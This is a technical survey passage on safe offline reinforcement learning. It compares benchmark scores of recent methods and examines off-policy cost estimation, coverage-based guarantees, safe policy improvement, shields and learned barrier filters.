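The benchmark reports two normalised scores for a policy with average episode reward $R$ and average episode cost $C$:

$$\text{reward score}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},\qquad\text{cost score}=\frac{C}{\text{cost limit}}.$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest episode rewards recorded for the task, so a policy can score below 0 or above 1. A policy counts as safe if its cost score is at most 1. Neither the reward total nor the cost total is discounted.

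The cost score depends on the limit, which matters when comparing papers. QPT averages 0.84 on the driving tasks with a limit of 10, which is a cost of 8.4. Under the limit of 5 that FOCAL uses there, the same behaviour would score 1.68 and count as unsafe. However, QPT accepts a new limit without retraining, so it might incur lower costs if given a limit of 5.

Second, the usual score averages over three training runs with 20 test episodes each. On one task, FOCAL has a cost score of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10. Costs cannot be negative, so one of the three runs must have scored about 1.9, nearly twice the permitted cost. The result still counts as safe because the average is within the limit.

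### Recent scores

The 2026 papers that introduce QPT and FOCAL have nine tasks in common, with the same limit of 10. The table gives the reward score first and the cost score second. The results for QPT and for copying safe runs come from the QPT paper, and those for FOCAL, FISOR and LSPC come from the FOCAL paper.

| Task | QPT | FOCAL | FISOR | LSPC | Copying safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
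| Car, Button 1 | −0.15, 0.87 | −0.01, 0.72 | −0.02, 0.26 | −0.04, 3.36 | 0.05, 0.51 |
| Car, Button 2 | −0.33, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.91 | 0.01, 0.58 | −0.11, 2.09 | −0.01, 0.71 |
| Car, Goal 1 | 0.60, 0.44 | 0.61, 0.80 | 0.49, 0.83 | 0.28, 1.17 | 0.39, 0.25 |
| Car, Goal 2 | 0.28, 0.64 | 0.21, 0.65 | 0.06, 0.33 | 0.17, 2.16 | 0.19, 0.68 |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.99, 0.78 | 0.81, 0.00 | 0.89, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.69 | 0.96, 0.89 |
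| Cheetah, speed limit | 1.01, 0.03 | 0.95, 0.00 | 0.89, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.31 | 0.90, 0.53 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 0.65, 0.58 | 0.13, 0.00 | −0.04, 0.00 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.55, 0.89 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 0.88, 0.45 | 0.83, 0.00 | 0.14, 0.55 | 0.73, 0.45 | 0.58, 0.45 |
| Walker, speed limit | 0.83, 0.47 | 0.72, 0.42 | 0.57, 0.97 | 0.80, 0.76 | 0.81, 0.31 |
| Average | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.49, 1.29 | 0.49, 0.58 |

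QPT has the highest average reward, but copying safe runs comes close on these tasks and has the same average cost. Copying safe runs also gets slightly more reward than FOCAL, though at a higher cost. The FOCAL paper compares its method with copying the whole dataset, including unsafe runs, which is a much easier baseline to beat on safety.

Copying safe runs stayed within the limit on 37 of the 38 tasks, and QPT did so on all 38. QPT's clearest advantage is on the driving tasks, where its average reward is 0.71, compared with 0.36 for copying. This is the best evidence in the comparison that a more elaborate method can earn much more reward without breaking the limit.

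FOCAL has zero cost on four of the speed-limit tasks partly because it, like FISOR, does not try to use up the permitted cost budget. On the swimmer task, both methods give up most of the available reward. FOCAL is much faster than FISOR. On the walking robot, 1,000 steps took 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR, whose diffusion model needs many passes to produce each action.

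CDT met the limit on all five tasks in the 2023 tests described earlier. In the later QPT paper, however, it exceeded a limit of 10 on 14 of the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

*LexiSafe* reports results on a different selection of 12 tasks. Its average reward is 0.79 on the five speed-limit tasks, against 0.77 for LSPC, and 0.61 on the seven Bullet tasks, against 0.54. Its costs are higher than LSPC's but within the limit. These are its developers' own figures, and some of the paper's averages are wrong. For example, the paper lists an average cost of 0.14 for copying safe runs on the speed-limit tasks, but the five individual costs average 0.52.

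### Baselines that disagree

The same baseline can look safe in one paper and dangerous in another, even with the same task and limit:

| Baseline and task | In the QPT paper | In the FOCAL paper |
|---|---|---|
| CPQ, hopper | 0.57, 0.00 | 0.25, 15.02 |
| BCQ-Lag, hopper | 0.12, 0.97 | 0.81, 14.96 |
| CPQ, walker | 0.31, 0.65 | 0.06, 4.10 |
| COptiDICE, walker | 0.09, 0.84 | 0.14, 4.04 |

Differences this large cast doubt on any ranking based on one paper's reruns. Neither paper explains the differences. One possible cause is that *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports the best configuration for each task, while the FOCAL paper uses a standard library's settings.

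Matching scores in two papers are not always independent results. On the other five shared non-Button tasks (the two Goal tasks, ant, cheetah and swimmer), the scores for CPQ, BCQ-Lag, COptiDICE and FISOR are identical in both papers to two decimal places. Separate training runs are very unlikely to produce 20 matching pairs of reward and cost, so these figures probably share a source, although the QPT team reports running the baselines itself. *LexiSafe*'s figures for FISOR and LSPC also match those of Koirala and colleagues on all 12 tasks, so they add no independent confirmation.

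LSPC's scores can depend heavily on who runs it. Koirala and colleagues report a cost score of 0.11 on the first Button task, while the FOCAL paper reports 3.36. The 0.11 is an average over three cost limits, and looser limits lower the score. But if LSPC behaved the same way in both evaluations, the limits would have to be about 30 times looser to explain the whole difference.

### Where are the inference methods?

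None of these four papers includes CVPO, VOCE, DRCORL or semi-gradient DICE in its results tables. Koirala and colleagues mention VOCE, but only as related work.

These scores therefore cannot show whether VOCE is better or worse than QPT, FOCAL or even copying safe runs. COptiDICE does not provide a reliable link between them. VOCE beat it on one set of data and QPT beat it on another, but the data, limits and tasks differ, and COptiDICE's own scores vary too much between papers for it to serve as a common baseline. The absence of VOCE is not evidence that it would do badly, though testing it on 38 tasks would take a long time because it is slow to train.

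The two families also overlap more than their names suggest. FISOR, LSPC and LexiSafe all imitate recorded actions with exponential weights, and an E-step anchored to the behaviour policy can also produce such weights. The results of these three methods are therefore evidence about that formula when it applies only to recorded actions, but not about CVPO's version, which samples actions from a policy that can move away from the data.

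A fair test would be to train VOCE on the DSRL data and compare it with a method that uses the same two critics but improves the policy by weighted imitation. Any difference in performance would then come from the inference step.

### What the scores leave out

Because the scores come from running finished policies in simulation, researchers can also use them to choose a method's settings, which a hospital or a power plant could not do. For each task, the QPT paper reports the safe configuration with the highest reward, or the one with the lowest cost if none is safe. FOCAL uses the same settings for every task, which is closer to real use, though its developers picked the number of candidates after comparing scores on five of the tasks. LexiSafe's developers tuned its settings by hand.

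This kind of selection can make an unsafe method look safe. Suppose ten configurations all have a true cost 10% above the limit, and test noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the limit. Each configuration then has a 16% chance of scoring below the limit. If the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will.

The benchmark's data are also unusually informative about danger. On the ant, hopper and cheetah speed-limit tasks, fewer than 3% of the recorded runs have zero cost, so a cost critic can learn from violations in nearly every run. When FOCAL trained on only the 20% of runs with the lowest cost, it stayed safe, but its reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on the hopper and from 0.81 to 0.46 on the ant. Even those runs contained violations, whereas a record of careful human operators may contain none. FISOR was unsafe when Xue and colleagues trained it on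 data with almost no violations.

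## Can a policy be shown to be safe before it is run?

Without test runs, any estimate of a new policy's cost has to come from off-policy evaluation. The most direct method is *importance sampling*. It gives more weight to a recorded run if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it:

$$\hat J_c(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)\left(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t c_t\right).$$

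Here $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $H$ is the number of steps in each (the *horizon*), and the states, actions and costs are those of run $i$. The method uses no critic, so it has no extrapolation error. Jiang and Xie (2025) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that the estimate is correct on average if $\beta$ gives some probability to every action that $\pi$ might take.

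At the junction, $H$ is 1. If 45% of the recorded robots went fast and the rest slowly, the best mixture gets the same weights as under COptiDICE, and the estimated cost is correct on average.

A policy that goes slowly, goes fast and cuts across with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a true expected cost of 3.1, but the estimate from the recorded runs is 2.1. No recorded run contains cutting across, so that action adds nothing to the estimate. A robot that always cut across would have an estimated cost of zero.

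The weights should average 1 but here average 0.9, which is a warning sign. Weighted importance sampling, a common variant, divides the estimate by that average and raises it to 2.3, but it still assumes that cutting across has about the same cost as the other two actions. Checking the weights also requires knowing the behaviour policy $\beta$. According to *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021), if the behaviour policy is unknown, its overlap with the new policy is unknown too, and a domain expert has to judge whether the estimate is credible.

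### Why long runs are harder

Jiang and Xie describe a problem with one state and two actions, in which the recorded agent chose at random and the new policy always takes the first action. Each step of a recorded run multiplies its weight by 2 if the agent took the first action and by 0 otherwise. After $H$ steps the weight is $2^H$ with probability $2^{-H}$ and zero the rest of the time, so its variance is $2^H-1$. If every matching run has the same total cost, the data requirement grows like this:

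| Steps per run | Recorded runs that match | Runs needed for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 102,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 105 million |

With 1,000 recorded runs of 20 steps, there is a 99.9% chance that none matches the policy at every step. The estimated cost is then zero, however dangerous the first action is. Yet those runs contain about 10,000 examples of that action, more than enough to estimate its cost.

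Smaller policy changes cause the same problem, but it grows more slowly with the length of the route. If the share of fast passages rises from the recorded 45% to the best mixture's two-thirds, the squared weight averages only 1.19 at one junction but about 35 million over a route with 100 junctions.

Refinements of importance sampling offer limited help. *Per-decision* importance sampling weights each step's cost only by the ratios up to that step, but *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that its error can still grow as $2^H$, and that weighted importance sampling can need on the order of $2^H$ runs. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) replaces the product with a ratio of how often the two policies visit each state. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) finds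 that using this ratio does not always reduce the variance when runs have a fixed length.

### What coverage buys

The *coverage coefficient* is the largest value of the ratio that COptiDICE uses as a weight, which compares how often the policy and the data take an action in a state:

$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)}.$$

It is 2 at any horizon in the two-action problem, 1.48 for the best mixture at the junction, and infinite for any policy that sometimes cuts across.

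When the coefficient is finite, a critic can estimate the policy's cost without the exponential growth. For a method that fits the Bellman equation directly, Jiang and Xie bound the error, up to a constant, by

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\mathcal F|/\Delta)}{n}}.$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible discounted total, $\mathcal F$ is a finite set of candidate critics, $\Delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $n$ is now the number of single steps. Doubling the coefficient doubles the amount of data required.

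The bound also requires the true Q-value to be among the candidates, a condition called *realisability*. The set must also satisfy *Bellman completeness*, which means that inserting any candidate into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives a function that is also in the set. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result that repeated fitting can diverge without this second condition, even with unlimited data and the true Q-value in the set. A bigger network may not restore completeness, because the Bellman update of each function it adds may fall outside the set.

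Strong assumptions about the critic can replace missing data. If reward were a linear function of the number that encodes the action, the two recorded actions would determine the value of cutting across without anyone trying it. This assumption is false at the junction, but the recorded data fit it perfectly.

### No worse than a reference policy

WSAC (weighted safe actor-critic) avoids judging arbitrary policies. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare the new policy with a *reference policy* that the data cover, such as the behaviour policy. Among candidate critics that roughly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data, WSAC picks the reward critic that makes the new policy look worst relative to the recorded actions and the cost critic that makes it look most expensive. With the behaviour policy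 as the reference, the new policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[Q_r(s,\pi)-Q_r(s,a)\right]-\lambda\max\left\{0,\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[Q_c(s,\pi)-Q_c(s,a)\right]\right\},$$

where $Q(s,\pi)$ is the average over the policy's actions and $a$ is the recorded action. The multiplier stays fixed. A policy that costs more than the reference pays $\lambda$ per unit, and a cheaper one gets no bonus.

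Wei and colleagues measure coverage by the root mean square of the ratio instead of its maximum:

$$C_2=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[\left(\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)}\right)^2\right]}.$$

Rare actions raise $C_2$ less than they raise the largest ratio. If one recorded robot in 1,000 cut across and the policy does so 10% of the time, the largest ratio is 100 but $C_2$ is only about 3.3. $C_2$ is still infinite if the policy takes an action that never occurs in the data.

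With probability at least $1-\Delta$, the returned policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies

$$J_r(\bar\pi)\ge J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})-\epsilon,\qquad J_c(\bar\pi)\le J_c(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\epsilon+\frac{V_{\max}}{\lambda},$$

with both totals multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so that they are averages per step. In words, the policy earns about as much as the reference or more, at about the same cost or less. The main part of $\epsilon$ is proportional to $V_{\max}C_2\sqrt{L/N}$, where $N$ is the number of recorded steps and $L$ grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate critics, policies and weights. A second part comes from imperfect policy optimisation and shrinks with more rounds.

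The data must be drawn independently from the behaviour policy's visitation distribution. The critics' function class must contain, at least approximately, the reward and cost Q-functions of every candidate policy, and any approximation error adds an error that more data cannot remove. The weight class must contain the reference policy's density ratio. This condition holds automatically when the reference is the behaviour policy, because its ratio is 1 everywhere. WSAC does not need Bellman completeness because it averages the Bellman error without squaring it.

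The guarantee is weak at realistic dataset sizes. With $\gamma=0.99$, $C_2=1.09$, $L=20$ and a million recorded steps, the main term is about 0.49, ignoring an unstated constant factor, when the highest possible reward is 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 2.4 billion recorded steps.

The theorem's guarantee also depends on how safe the reference is. If 90% of the recorded robots went fast, their expected cost was 3.7, and a new policy with the same cost would satisfy the theorem but exceed the cost limit of 3.

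A further problem is that the printed algorithm's update penalizes every action whose cost exceeds the reference policy's average, whereas the objective above penalizes a policy only if its average cost exceeds the reference's. Suppose the reference goes slowly 55% of the time and fast 45%, for an average reward of 4.9 and an average cost of 2.35. The cost of going fast is 1.65 above that average, so at $\lambda=10$ its value drops from 6 to −10.5. The robot then always goes slowly and gets a reward of 4, less than the reference, even with exact critics. The proof seems to need either a reference that takes a single action in each state or a penalty on the policy's average cost.

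Wei and colleagues conjectured that methods that adjust $\lambda$ during training cannot work with such limited coverage, because they must estimate the cost of every intermediate policy. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) give a counterexample in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*. Their method, PDOCRL, adjusts multipliers but optimises visiting ratios, much as COptiDICE does. If the data cover one optimal policy, PDOCRL returns a nearly optimal policy that exceeds each limit by at most an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. This bound is relative to the limit itself rather than to a reference policy. The guarantee requires that the user know an upper bound on the optimal policy's coverage coefficient, that some policy stay strictly below the limits, and that the critics' class again contain the value functions of every candidate policy.

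Both methods return an even mixture of the policies from all training rounds. At the junction, two-thirds of these policies might always go fast and the rest always go slowly. The average cost is then 3, but an operator who draws one policy and keeps it will probably get one with an expected cost of 4.

### Falling back on the old policy

*Safe policy improvement* is an older form of the same idea. Given a baseline policy $\pi_b$, the aim is a new policy that satisfies

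$$\Pr\left(J_r(\pi)\ge J_r(\pi_b)-\zeta\right)\ge 1-\Delta,$$

where $\zeta$ is a permitted loss. "Safe" here means that reward is unlikely to fall by much. A well-known algorithm, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), counts how often each state-action pair occurs. If the count is at or below a threshold, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It moves the remaining probability to the best-looking of the well-recorded actions.

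Suppose 54 of 100 recorded robots went slowly, 45 went fast and one cut across. With a threshold of 3, SPIBB leaves cutting across at 1%, because one example is too few to justify a change, and assigns the other 99% to going fast. Expected reward rises from 4.9 to 6.0, so the improvement guarantee holds, but expected cost rises from 2.4 to 4.1, which exceeds the cost limit.

### An average or every step

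A limit at every step requires that the robot never enter an unsafe state, which a limit on expected cost does not. WSAC and PDOCRL address expected cost, and SPIBB addresses expected reward.

A very small average cost limits the share of runs that can contain a violation. If each violation costs 1 and costs are undiscounted, an expected total of 0.01 means that at most 1% of runs contain a violation. With discounting at $\gamma=0.99$, the same limit allows violations at step 100 in up to 2.7% of runs. A limit of 3 allows violations in every run.

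A limit on the probability of a violation lies between the two. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds such a limit to safe policy improvement by using a *shield*, a rule that removes dangerous actions before the learner chooses among the rest. Most shields require a known model of the world. This one is built from the dataset, together with a list of unsafe and target states and knowledge of which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

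The method estimates the probability of each transition and puts an interval around it. The half-width is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\Delta_T)}{2N(s,a)}},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the action occurs in that state and $\Delta_T$ is the permitted failure probability divided by the number of transitions. The method then assumes the worst probabilities inside the intervals and calculates the chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, if the agent takes the given action and the safest ones afterwards. The shield permits the action if this chance exceeds $1-\theta$.

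An action with no data gets the widest possible interval. If cutting across could lead to an unsafe state, the shield treats that outcome as almost certain and blocks the action. Even an action with 100 examples has an interval half-width of about 0.22 when there are 800 possible transitions and the total failure probability is 0.1. At $\theta=0.2$, the shield could block that action even if none of the examples led to an unsafe state.

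Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every permitted action leaves open a way to continue with a risk of at most $\theta$. The risk over the whole run can still exceed $\theta$, because the policy need not continue in the safest way and the shield does not count risks already taken. Suppose a route offers a shortcut at each of ten steps, each with a 10% chance of disaster, and is otherwise harmless. At $\theta=0.2$ the shield permits every shortcut, but a robot that takes all ten has a 65% chance of disaster.

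They tested shielded and unshielded versions of SPIBB and of DUIPI, a method that penalises uncertain values, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The tasks were random decision problems with 50 states, a boat above a waterfall (26 states), a slippery grid with holes (64 states) and a simplified Pacman game (117,649 states). With little data, the shielded versions generally did better, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With plenty of data, the two versions usually performed alike.

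Galesloot and colleagues judged safety by reward, which was negative only in unsafe states. A negative average therefore means that a policy sometimes enters unsafe states, but a policy can enter them and still have a positive average.

The formal guarantee also assumes that every state has at least one permitted action. When no action passes, the program uses those closest to the threshold. In Pacman, $\theta$ was 0.01, and with a million possible transitions, an action that might lead straight to a ghost would need about 84,000 examples in that exact state for a half-width below 0.01. The program therefore probably used this fallback for many of its decisions, so the good results support the heuristic more than the theorem. The method cannot handle a robot with continuous sensor readings, because it needs a list of states.

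### A filter learned from the record

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, aim for safety at every step in continuous systems. They learn a *barrier function* $B(s)$, which should be positive in states from which the system can stay safe and negative elsewhere. Its training target is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\left\{\ell(s),\,B(s')\right\},$$

where $\ell(s)$ is negative in failure states. This resembles FISOR's hazard value with the sign reversed, and it also uses expectiles over recorded transitions to avoid evaluating unseen actions.

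When the system runs, a filter takes the action proposed by an ordinary policy and changes it as little as possible, subject to

$$\dot B(s,a)+\kappa(B(s))\ge 0.$$

$\dot B$ is the barrier's rate of change, and $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0) = 0$. The barrier's value may fall, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

That holds only if the barrier and the rate of change are exact. In practice both come from neural networks, and Tayal and colleagues say the learned barrier is not a formally verified certificate. The filter also reintroduces unseen actions, because it searches all possible actions for a safe correction. It predicts their effects with a learned model that assumes effects vary linearly with the action, so the model must extrapolate for an emergency manoeuvre that is not in the data.

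On a task where a vehicle must avoid an obstacle, a cloned policy was safe in 48.9% of episodes without the filter and 98.3% with it. FISOR was safe in 95.8%. Two methods that limit average cost, BEAR with a multiplier and COptiDICE, were safe in 65.1% and 68.9%. Replacing the filter's learned model with the true equations of motion raised its safety rate to 99.5%, so model error may account for much of the remaining risk. The filter also had the fewest violations on five simulated walking, running and swimming robots, which are far beyond the size the shield can handle. But if each trip is safe with 98.3% probability, a vehicle that makes 100 independent trips has about an 82% chance of at least one unsafe trip.
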